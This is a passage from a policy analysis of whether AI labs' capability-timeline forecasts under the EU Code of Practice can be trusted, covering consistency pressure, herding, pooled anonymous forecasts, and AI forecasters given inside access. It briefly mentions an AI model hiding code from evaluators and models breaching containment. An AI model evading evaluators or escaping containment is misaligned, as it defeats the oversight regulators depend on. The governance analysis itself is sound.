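The test would be hard to run on labs because four timelines revised once a year produce few revisions to compare. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes pooling forecasts of different events to make the test more powerful when each event has only a few. Pooling would help less if one strong new model moved all four timelines together. Even an honest lab's expected date can slip later every month that the capability fails to arrive, which could look like anchoring. Forecasting the probability that a capability arrives by a fixed deadline avoids this problem, as long as the record includes the cases where the capability arrived.

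### Why changing a forecast can look bad

One reason to stay close to an old figure is that observers take consistency as a sign of competence. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested this by asking students to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two passages, which the students knew contained the same number. In one group, each student also knew that someone would compare the gap between their two estimates with another student's gap, then choose one of the two students to do a third task and receive €10.

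The average gap was 17.3 in this group and 53.8 in a group that nobody was choosing from. The students were right about what the choosers wanted, since 75% of choosers picked the student with the smaller gap. In the group without a prize, students with smaller gaps also made more accurate estimates. That relationship disappeared where consistency could win the prize, presumably because poor estimators also kept their estimates consistent, so a small gap no longer helped choosers identify the better estimators. The later journal version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), also concludes that people act consistently because others value it. If regulators or journalists treat a steady timeline as a sign of a well-run lab, poorly run labs may keep their timelines steady too.

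In another of the 2011 experiments, staying consistent made people's answers less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann showed 54 people a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them according to how accurately they estimated the number. About half wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter recorded, before everyone learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. The others saw that figure before they wrote anything. The final estimates of those who had already written one down were, on average, about 512 peas further from the truth than the others'. For 23 of the 28 people in that group, moving towards 2,615 would have improved their first estimate. The experiment was small, but participants lost money by sticking to their guesses, so politeness alone doesn't explain why they did it.

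People expect AI to change, unlike the number of peas in a bowl. Falk and Zimmermann point out that sticking to an old view can look rigid or even stupid when people know that circumstances have changed. A lab that moves its date after releasing a much stronger model has an obvious explanation. But a lab's forecast is worth having because it can draw on evidence outsiders lack, such as an unreleased model or a private test result. The pressure to be consistent should be stronger when the new evidence is of this kind, because outsiders would see the forecast change without seeing why.

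Official standards can add to the pressure. Tetlock and Mellers quote a 2007 standard for American intelligence analysts, under which an analysis "exhibits consistency of analysis over time, or highlights changes and explains rationale". The EU Code's log of changes works in a similar way. Requiring an explanation is sensible, but a lab then has to do more work and answer more questions when it changes its forecast date than when it repeats it.

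### Staying close to everyone else

A lab that wants to look well informed may also move its forecast towards the consensus. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who start from a shared expectation, receive some private evidence, and want others to think their evidence is good.

Suppose the industry expects a capability in 24 months, while a lab's own evidence alone points to 8. If both deserve equal weight, the lab's honest best guess is 16. If it publishes 16, readers who trust it can work out that its evidence pointed to 8, and they will later judge the lab by how close 8 was to the truth. The lab expects 16 to be closer, so it would prefer readers to think that its evidence pointed to 16. A lab with that evidence would honestly publish 20, halfway between 16 and 24, so this lab publishes 20 too.

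Readers who understand this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value, which removes the benefit of shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters still don't report honestly. Their forecasts are no longer biased towards the shared expectation, but the desire to look like a good forecaster makes the forecasts less precise, and readers can no longer work out exactly what evidence the forecaster had.

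Competition can instead encourage bold forecasts. When only the most accurate forecaster wins, few rivals will share the credit for a bold forecast that comes true. In the example, the lab would move its published forecast from the honest 16 towards 8. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasters whose errors fit this kind of exaggeration. So concern for reputation may not always make forecasts cautious, because a lab that wants to be known for predicting an advance first may publish dates that are too early. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and outright bias in one model, and a lab could easily have all three motives.

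Forecasters may also be less drawn to the consensus when predicting AI than when predicting the economy, because the date of a new AI capability is unusually uncertain. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that people reported their evidence more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

### The appeal of vagueness

A lab can avoid most of these calculations by publishing a forecast that nobody can score. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency blamed for unpredictable events will rationally make its estimates "as qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable as it can get away with".

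The Brier model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab gains by being vague. The lab that believes 40% and reports 25% has an expected penalty of about 0.34, of which 0.26 is its Brier score and 0.08 is the burden. If a vague statement incurs neither, the lab will prefer it whenever the damage to its credibility and its relations with the regulator is less than 0.34. Most of that 0.34 comes from p(1 − p), which even an honest forecaster can't avoid and which is largest when p is 50%. So the lab gains most from vagueness when it is least sure what will happen, and an outsider who heard only "could" couldn't tell that the lab put the probability near 50%.

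Forecasters rarely give self-protection as their reason for avoiding numbers. According to Tetlock and Mellers, intelligence officials say that numbers would imply too much rigour, that words better express uncertainty, and that probabilities don't apply to unique events. A lab could raise the same objections to forecasting its next model's capabilities. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the claims about rigour and uncertainty, because a forecaster with a wide range of probabilities in mind can state that range. They take the point about unique events more seriously, though they argue that scoring many forecasts together is still informative.

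Requiring numbers would prevent the vaguest answers, though a lab could still give a 10th percentile of two months and a 90th percentile of ten years for when a capability will arrive. A lab could also raise its average score by forecasting more things that are easy to predict, as Tetlock and Mellers expect managers to do when they are judged on accuracy. Regulators would therefore need to choose at least some of the questions.

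### When the forecaster controls the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model assumes that forecasters can't affect what they predict, but labs can, because they decide when to train and release their AI models, how much computing power to use, and how hard to test for a dangerous ability.

Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers made earnings appear to grow steadily by changing when they shipped goods to customers and by prepaying for services. This cost the company money.

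A lab could manage its forecasts in the same way. Suppose it has given a 90% chance that its models won't pass the hacking test by 31 December, and in early December its newest model solves 19 of the 40 challenges, one short of the threshold. Better tools might get it to 20, but the lab could wait until January to try them. If it had forecast a pass instead, it would have a reason to spend December getting the model to solve one more challenge. In both cases the forecast would come true and the lab's score would improve without its having predicted anything well. Delaying the model's release shouldn't help by itself, because the EU Code's timelines also cover unreleased models, but delaying the test could, because a lab can't report a pass on a test it hasn't run.

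A forecast can also become a target. If executives announce a capability for next spring, staff may hurry to deliver it, and the lab could end up with a dangerous model sooner than if it had announced nothing. A forecast can instead lead a lab to postpone a training run, which can make the forecast wrong, so a regulator that rewarded only accuracy would sometimes penalise labs for being cautious.

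Making forecasts conditional on computing power would account for such delays, but a lab that used slightly more or less than the stated amount could say its forecast no longer applied. An outside evaluator who ran the tests on fixed dates, with a fixed level of effort, would make manipulation harder.

### Publishing one figure and believing another

Supporters can accept all of this and still say that the duty improves a lab's judgment. To shade 40% down to 25%, a lab first has to know that it believes 40%. The same is true of dates. Suppose the right average wait is 12 months for the lab that finds early and late arrivals equally bad. If the lab wrongly believes the average is 24 months, it will publish 16.6 months when 8.3 would be best, and its expected loss will be 28% higher. Even a self-interested lab therefore has a reason to work out the truth before deciding what to tell the regulator.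 Its private forecast, and the decisions that depend on it, might improve even if the published forecast is poor.

This reply works only if the lab makes a private forecast and uses it. Its lawyers may object to a memo that gives 40% when the official filing gives 25%, because the memo could be used as evidence that the filing was misleading. The simplest way to avoid that risk is never to write down the private figure. Staff who missed the discussion would then know only the official one. In the anchoring example, a security team that planned around 17.6 months would be more than nine months late by its executives' estimate.

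Decision-makers may also have little to do with the forecast. Tetlock and Mellers warn that organisations facing unpredictable blame set up "buffer bureaucracies", offices that display the right values to outsiders and accomplish little else. If a compliance team writes the timelines and executives just sign them, the lab can meet the requirement every year without anyone in charge thinking harder about when a capability will arrive.

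Scoring a lab's published forecasts instead of its private ones could make its beliefs less accurate. Suppose a lab publishes 25% for events it privately gives a 40% chance, and over the years 40% of them happen. Its private estimates were right. But if only the published figures survive, new managers may conclude that the lab's forecasters underestimate by 15 points and raise the next private estimate from 40% to 55%.

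Finally, people may come to believe what they have published. The volunteers who committed to a guess at the number of peas had a financial incentive to use the new information, both privately and publicly, but many still stayed close to their first guess. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this mainly to a wish to look consistent, which they allow may include looking consistent to oneself. An executive who has spent a year defending a date to regulators could likewise come to believe it, especially if they have slipped into defensive bolstering, in which people put their effort into justifying a view they have already taken. The lab would then have no better private forecast to use in its decisions.

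## The case for confidential, pooled or outside forecasts

Much of the pressure that distorts a forecast comes from readers who know which lab made it. They can blame the lab for a miss, invest because of a bold date, or notice that this year's figure differs from last year's. Someone could therefore think that explicit forecasts are useful but that labs shouldn't publish them under their own names. Labs could instead forecast anonymously, or outsiders could make the forecasts.

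### The pooled forecast discussed by the EU's signatories

On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a forum in which the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code of Practice, discussed an anonymous forecasting scheme. Each company would answer a fixed set of questions, perhaps twice a year, and only the combined answers would be reported. The aim was an overall industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, was involved in the discussion. Signatories had questions about how often they would have to answer and how the exercise would relate to compliance.

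To comply with the Code, a company can draw on pooled forecasts, but it must still estimate when its own models will reach its next risk tier. If the industry's median forecast is 14 months and the company's training plan suggests 6, it can't honestly report 14 months as its own estimate.

Under the present duty, each company defines the tiers it forecasts. Asking every company the same questions would fix this weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions it barely controls and can't easily compare. If every company had to forecast when its models would pass the same hacking test, the AI Office could at least combine the answers.

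The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the scheme. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* doesn't list forecasting among the topics, though the meeting ended with an unspecified update on "ongoing initiatives". *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026) explains that the AI Office promised only high-level summaries of these meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, so work may be continuing unreported.

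### What a lab gains by answering anonymously

Rivals learn much less about Lab A's research from reading that the median lab expects a capability in 14 months than from reading that Lab A expects it in six. Anonymity also protects a lab from ridicule if its date was wrong, and from having to explain in public why the date changed.

Pooling can also weaken the incentive to distort a forecast. In the earlier Brier-score model, a lab that believed 40% and faced a burden of *c* = 0.3 for reporting high probabilities reported 25%. If regulators see only the average of *n* labs' answers and base every lab's burden on it, a change in one lab's answer moves the average by 1/*n* as much, so the understatement shrinks from *c*/2 to *c*/(2*n*). With five labs, the understatement is 3 percentage points and the lab reports 37%; with fifteen, it is 1 point and the lab reports 39%.

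This assumes that each lab cares as much about its own accuracy as it would if named. If the penalty for inaccuracy is *w* times the Brier score, the understatement is c/(2wn), and anonymity may reduce *w* as well. Five anonymous labs each understate less than a named one only if *w* stays above a fifth of its original value. An organiser could preserve some of the penalty by keeping the named answers, scoring them, and privately sending each lab its own results. If the organiser deletes the names, no one can use the answers to tell which labs have been accurate over time.

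### How far a median hides its members

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, but the safety chapter covers only about 5 to 15 companies, so a lab would have limited anonymity in a pool.

Suppose five labs forecast that a capability is 6, 10, 14, 20 and 30 months away. The median is 14 months and the mean is 16. The table shows what a reader can work out from the median and from the mean, depending on what they already know.

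| What the reader already knows | What the median reveals | What the mean reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that five labs answered | One of the five said 14 | The five answers add up to 80 |
| Its own answer, 20 | One of the other four said 14 | The other four add up to 60 |
| Four answers: 6, 10, 20 and 30 | The fifth lab said 14 | The fifth lab said 14 |
| Four answers: 10, 14, 20 and 30 | The fifth lab said 14 or less | The fifth lab said 6 |

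Few readers would know four labs' answers exactly, but many could guess them roughly, because executives talk about timelines in interviews and staff move between labs. With fifteen labs, a reader would need fourteen answers to work out the last one. A median also reveals less than a mean, because it reveals the missing answer only when that answer is the middle one.

Repeating the exercise reveals more about individual answers. Suppose a sixth lab joins in the next round, the others don't change their answers, and the median rises from 14 to 17 months. With six labs, the median is halfway between the third and fourth answers. The third is still 14, so the fourth must be 20, and the new lab must have answered 20 or more. If the organiser had published means of 16 and then 18, a reader could calculate the new lab's exact answer, 6 × 18 − 5 × 16 = 28 months. The organiser could reduce the leak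 by rounding to the nearest half-year or by inviting less advanced companies, though those companies know less about what the best models will soon do.

A median is also harder to manipulate than a mean. If the lab whose real forecast is 6 months answers 120 to make the industry look slow, the mean rises from 16 to 38.8 months, but the median rises only from 14 to 20.

### What gets lost in the pool

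The median's same resistance to extreme answers is a problem when the extreme answer is right. Suppose the lab that said 6 months sees an alarming result in a private test and changes its answer to 2. The median stays at 14. Regulators ask labs for forecasts because one lab may know something nobody else does, and the median discards that information.

The median is also the wrong figure for anyone preparing defences. If each lab forecasts its own models, the median of five forecasts is the date by which the third lab to get there expects to have the capability. A cybersecurity agency needs to be ready for the first, which in the example arrives eight months sooner. Publishing the earliest forecast would solve this, but readers would try to guess which lab made it, and with five labs they would often be right.

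The organiser could instead ask every lab when *any* lab will have the capability. All of them would then be predicting the same event, so averaging can cancel out their errors. If each lab is typically wrong by 10 months and their errors are unrelated, the average of five forecasts is typically wrong by about 4.5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 9.2 months, so pooling hardly helps. Labs buy similar chips and read the same research, which suggests a high correlation. It would rise further if each lab looked up the previous median forecast before answering.

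A good forecast takes senior people's time, but every lab gets the pooled result whether or not it worked on its own answer, so the easiest way to take part is to stay close to the last median. A busy compliance officer could submit that median plus or minus a month, and nobody outside the exercise could tell. This free-riding matters more for the lab's judgment than for the public's information. The pooled figure might stay accurate despite one or two careless answers, but the labs that gave them would have learned nothing.

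Pooling might affect how labs race each other. A lab that expected to need 20 months would learn it is behind if the pooled median is 14. At its July meeting, the taskforce discussed clauses under which a company might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models. According to CADE, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A pooled forecast could make such a change easier to argue for inside a company, even though it isn't evidence that a rival has released anything.

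### Forecasts that trigger regulation

The other way to avoid self-serving forecasts is to assign them to a forecaster other than the lab. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes using AI models. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models and give them read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned.

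If the probability crossed a threshold, the lab would have to pause development while people audited it. The lab could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck prefers this to rules that apply only after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, because that may be too late.

The forecasts would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, Abaluck imagines that OpenAI opens general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to GPT-7 is a substantial contributing factor.

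Nobody can check directly whether a forecaster is good at questions like this. If the disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009, although the second implies three times the risk. And if a high forecast makes the lab pause the release, that forecast never resolves, so only forecasts low enough to let the lab continue get tested.

Abaluck's answer is to score the forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as release dates and the test results of unreleased models. They could, for example, predict how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Predicting the next model's figure would be a good test of whether a forecaster understands AI progress, but it's less clear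 that someone who does this well can also tell a 1% chance of a pandemic from a 3% chance.

The threshold is also an open problem. Abaluck says a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, and leaves lower thresholds for separate analysis.

A lab that can't alter the forecast could still distort the evidence behind it. Researchers who know that their notes might halt a training run may write more cautiously, or discuss their findings in person instead. Abaluck would punish wilful concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal charges, and would have auditors check that the evaluators receive complete information. Deleted files would be easier to detect than unrecorded conversations. These measures also wouldn't stop an AI model from hiding code from the evaluators on its own, which Abaluck doesn't expect anyone to prevent entirely.

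### Whether AI forecasters are good enough

When Abaluck wrote in June 2026, the best AI forecasters seemed about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The proposal therefore calls for superforecasters to supplement the AI models until the models match them. The accuracy comparison was indirect because the human forecasts on the benchmark came only from July 2024. Abaluck used two older AI models to link those questions to the ones that newer models answered in 2025 and 2026.

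However, Abaluck found that the best AI models of 2025 and 2026 had better Brier scores on the same benchmark than the best of 2024, by a margin that chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time. Models trained with more computing power also tended to forecast more accurately, though developers don't disclose how much they used for most recent models.

Good AI forecasters are useful even without access to a lab. They are cheap enough to run on the same hundred questions every day, so a regulator could compare a lab's estimate with an outside one based on public evidence. But a public benchmark doesn't show how well the systems would use a lab's private training data, or whether they would notice that someone had left something out of it. Abaluck's list of things still to test includes whether models with inside information beat public forecasts.

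### Inside information and independence

Human outsiders are already getting some inside access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the labs.

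Embedded evaluators assess risks and are not required to forecast, but they would be well placed to do so. They could see the training plan and the private test results without having a financial stake in the outcome.

To see how much access to information matters, suppose a lab's published dates are 6 months too late on average and scatter by about 4 months around that average. An outsider has no bias but less information, and scatters by 8 months. The lab's typical error is √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 months, which is slightly smaller than the outsider's. An embedded evaluator with no bias and a scatter of 5 months would beat both. Anyone who had tracked the lab's forecasts long enough to notice the 6-month bias could also beat both by subtracting it, which would leave an error of 4 months.

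However, an evaluator who depends on the lab for access may become biased. The European Commission asks experts whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods, on what grounds a company may redact or delay their reports, and whether reports should say if redactions affect the conclusions. The last question already applies to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's embedded staff found most informative.

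A regulator with a good outside forecast can make better decisions and force the lab to do the same, even if the lab's executives never change their minds. The executives' own beliefs improve only if they read the outside forecast and have to explain why theirs differs. If the forecasting model or the embedded team becomes the official source of forecast dates, people in the lab may stop producing their own.

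### Who can check a confidential forecast

Advocates of publication object to all of these schemes because customers, independent researchers and voters cannot score a confidential forecast, and so have no reason to believe a lab that says its private estimates have been excellent. They add that anonymity takes away the reward for being right, since the lab that makes the best forecast in a pool of five gets no public credit for it.

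When outside forecasters publish under their own names, their predictions can later be checked against events. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated predictions about AI progress. In February 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later revised this to about 75% as more data arrived.

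The 65% figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. Readers could see and dispute those choices because the original predictions were public. The exercise also changed what they expected next. At 65% of the original pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which they had placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

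Lifland and Kokotajlo don't sell AI models, so they had less to lose than a lab might by admitting that their forecasts had been too early. But their example shows that much of the checking happens after publication, and little of it would be possible if only an anonymous median were published.

Defenders of confidentiality can answer that the AI Office can do the checking. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for the providers of the riskiest models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel of independent scientists contributed questions to later requests, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, about recent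 incidents in which models breached containment. The same scientists could write forecasting questions and compare the answers with events, but outsiders would then have to trust the AI Office's account of the result.

The AI Office could give outsiders more information by holding each lab's named forecasts and publishing them once their dates had passed. By then, a forecast that a capability would arrive in 2027 would reveal little to rivals about current research, and anyone could score its accuracy. The delay would protect commercial secrets much better than it would protect the lab from blame, because the lab would still know, while writing the forecast, that people would eventually read it with its name attached.

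## Whether having to justify a judgment improves it

A lab that expects readers to question its forecast might think harder about the date it predicts, or it might only word the forecast more carefully. Psychologists have run experiments on both effects since the 1970s. They use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify a judgment to others.

### An experiment with four audiences

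Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The researchers promised one group anonymity and told everyone else to expect to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of those expecting a conversation knew nothing about their partner's views, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative on such issues.

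The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. About half the participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise". The rest rated the policies first. Those expecting a conversation knew that their partner would see the ratings.

Trained readers then scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7, regardless of which side a person took. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. People scored higher if they also worked out how such considerations fit together, for instance by supporting the penalty only when guilt was certain.

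The table gives the average complexity of the thoughts and the average liberalism of the ratings, where 7 is the most liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, stand first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
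| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who wrote them down before taking a stand and didn't know their partner's views. They expected objections but couldn't tell which ones, so they considered several in advance, which Tetlock and his co-authors call pre-emptive self-criticism. Judging by the reported test statistics, this group scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the anonymous group, a large difference for a psychology experiment. But its average was still only about 2, below the score for clearly seeing two sides.

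People who knew their partner's views, and wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand, tended to conform to those views. Those expecting a liberal partner gave ratings 1.1 points more liberal than those expecting a conservative one. Both groups' thoughts were only slightly more complex than those of people with no audience.

Conformity seems to have changed what people thought as well as what they said. Even the thoughts they wrote down under a promise of confidentiality leaned towards the partner's views. People expecting a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for people expecting a conservative. Adjusting for these thoughts reduced the audience's effect on the ratings but did not eliminate it, so some of the shift was probably only in what people said.

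People who rated the policies straight away barely shifted, perhaps because they hadn't had time to imagine how their partner saw the issues. The researchers had expected people to conform without thinking. The experiment measured views only while people still expected the conversation, so it's unclear how long the shifts lasted. Tetlock, interviewed by Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their old view once the audience has gone.

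Among people who took a stand first, those expecting to justify it wrote simpler thoughts than those with no audience. They engaged in defensive bolstering, spending their effort on reasons why they were right and their critics wrong. Taking a stand anonymously didn't have this effect (the difference between 1.64 and 1.56 is well within chance), so bolstering required both taking a stand and expecting to justify it.

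These people knew about the conversation before they rated anything, so advance notice didn't protect them. A lab could likewise know for years that it would have to justify a forecast and still pick the date first and look for reasons afterwards.

### Predictions with right answers

Opinions about capital punishment have no right answer, so this experiment can't show whether more complex thinking is more accurate. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with right answers. Participants read how real people had answered 16 items from a personality test, then predicted how the same people had answered another 16 and said how confident they were. One group made their predictions anonymously. Another learned before reading anything that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after reading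 the first 16 answers.

People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones than either of the other groups, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Those told late had presumably already formed an impression. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) attributes both improvements to more complex thinking.

More realistic confidence would help a lab even if its median forecast stayed the same. Suppose its forecasters put the 50th percentile for a capability at 12 months and the 10th percentile at 9 months, which is overconfident. Because they expect hard questions, they then think of more ways the capability could arrive early and move the 10th percentile to 5 months. A security team that accepts a one-in-ten risk of being late would have to finish four months sooner.

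Whether accountability improves accuracy is less certain. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio tested 112 people on clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy.

Tetlock and colleagues report that accountability has made people less overconfident, whereas raising the importance of a task has made them more so. Labs may therefore still benefit from having to justify their judgments, even though so much already depends on them.

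### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to work out when accountability reduces bias and when it does nothing or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they will have to justify a judgment before they form it, and if their audience:

- has views they don't know
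- cares about accuracy
- cares about how they reached the judgment, not just what it was
- knows a reasonable amount about the subject
- has a legitimate reason to ask

Unless all of these conditions hold, people have easier ways to cope with having to justify a judgment. They can tell an audience what it wants to hear if they know its views, and they can give a poorly informed audience an argument that only sounds good. If they think the audience has no right to ask, they may assert their views more forcefully or stop trying.

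Few real arrangements meet every condition. Tetlock told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

An experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), which Tetlock and colleagues describe, shows how accountability can make a bad decision worse. People playing managers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. They found it hard to write off sunk costs, money already spent that they could not recover. An AI executive who has promised the board a new capability by spring might similarly keep to that date and buy more computing power, even when test results suggest it will take longer.

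### The pull of irrelevant evidence

Accountability can also harm judgment when it makes people think more. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to make two predictions, one of them a student's grade average. Some participants were told only how many hours a week the student, Robert, studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others were also told facts that people in an earlier test had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as how often Robert played tennis and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Before showing participants any of this information, Tetlock and Boettger told half of them to expect a taped interview about how they had used it.

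The researchers told everyone to predict the university's average, about 3.0, if they felt they had no useful information. The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, averaged over the high and low study hours. Each figure comes from 20 people.

| What participants knew | Not accountable | Accountable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
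| Study hours and evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant facts made everyone more cautious, but the accountable group almost stopped using the study hours. With the irrelevant facts included, their predictions were only 18% as far from the average as without them, compared with 55% for the others. The second task, about a psychotherapy patient, produced the same pattern.

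Accountable people made slightly bolder predictions when the extra evidence was useful, so they weren't just giving safer answers. They used more of the information they had, whether or not it was useful. In their notes, they worked hard to find meaning in trivia. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took playing sports as a sign of high energy.

A lab has plenty of weak evidence, such as rumours about rivals, remarks at conferences and scores on loosely related tests. Suppose it would normally expect a capability in 24 months, but its own hacking tests justify a forecast of 8. If irrelevant evidence diluted that 16-month shift as much as it did for the undergraduates, forecasters who expected no questions would say about 15 months, and those preparing for an interview would say about 21. Nobody has shown that AI experts would dilute their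 evidence this much. It would still be sensible for a regulator to ask which two or three pieces of evidence moved the estimate most, because asking for every relevant consideration could encourage labs to pad their answers.

### What happens with professionals

*Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied accountability among advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Participants first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to account for their predictions.

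Accountability made research staff and client account managers rely more on the data, but it made creative staff, who write and design the advertisements, rely on it less. According to the study, this is because people lean towards the style of judgment their own department respects, and creative departments respect intuition. Accountability could therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

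The professionals handled poor evidence better than the undergraduates did. When the research data were a poor guide to what consumers would like, accountable professionals gave more weight to their own judgment. But accountability also made people more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, which conflicts with Tetlock and Kim's finding.

Labs have similar divisions. In the invented example, the heads of research and security disagreed about whether a model could find and copy a file once inside a network. If each has to justify an estimate to their own department, the researchers may expect optimism about the model and the security staff may expect caution. The two heads might then move further apart and become more certain. Making both answer to the same outsider should weaken the pressure to match their departments' expectations.

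A newer experiment with professionals is more encouraging. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer and recalled the facts more accurately. They also avoided recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last. That bias could easily affect a lab that writes its forecast the week after an impressive test result. But the task was still artificial, and it measured how well people handled a case they had just read rather than how well they predicted events months away.

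Reviews since 2015 support a cautious version of the same conclusion. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, but warns that the findings don't always carry over to public institutions. The most common finding is that people take longer to decide. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, examined 57 studies set in organisations and found both benefits and harms.

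The evidence is narrow. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites figures from the 2019 review showing that about 83% of the experiments took place in laboratories and 73% mostly used students. In the experiments that produced the main conditions, people made their judgments in a single session and risked little more than an awkward conversation. None worked for a company that had to issue a dated prediction every year under its own name. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how one person at an AI lab might think than of what the lab would publish.

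### What a lab knows about its readers

A lab usually has a good idea of what its readers want to hear. Investors want to hear about fast progress, while many critics, and perhaps regulators, want a warning that danger is close. The lab's position is therefore very different from that of someone talking to a stranger whose views they don't know.

But these readers want different things, and the 1989 experiment gave each person only one partner. A lab facing several audiences might consider more objections because it can't please all of them. It might also look for wording that offends nobody, such as "the coming years". Tetlock told Beck that answering to too many audiences can lead to "analysis paralysis".

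Writing for a reader who is known to disagree may make people's reasoning more balanced. Most participants in the 1989 experiment were liberal. Among those who wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, people expecting a conservative partner put 74% of their thoughts on the side they favoured, about the same as people who didn't know their partner's views (75%) and less than people with no audience (82%). But they also shifted their positions towards their partner's. If a lab asked a well-known sceptic of short timelines to review its forecast, it might get a more balanced argument and a later date, but the later date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

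A rule could make it harder for a lab to guess its audience's views. Confidential filing would remove investors and the press from the audience. The AI Office could avoid hinting at what date it considers reasonable. It could also pick reviewers by lot from a group of experts who disagree about timelines, without telling the lab in advance who they are.

However, no rule can hide the consequences of a forecast from the lab making it. A lab that doesn't know whether its reviewer expects fast or slow progress can still know that forecasting a later date means less work. In the experiment, by contrast, the partner couldn't fine anyone or delay a product.

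### When a lab makes up its mind

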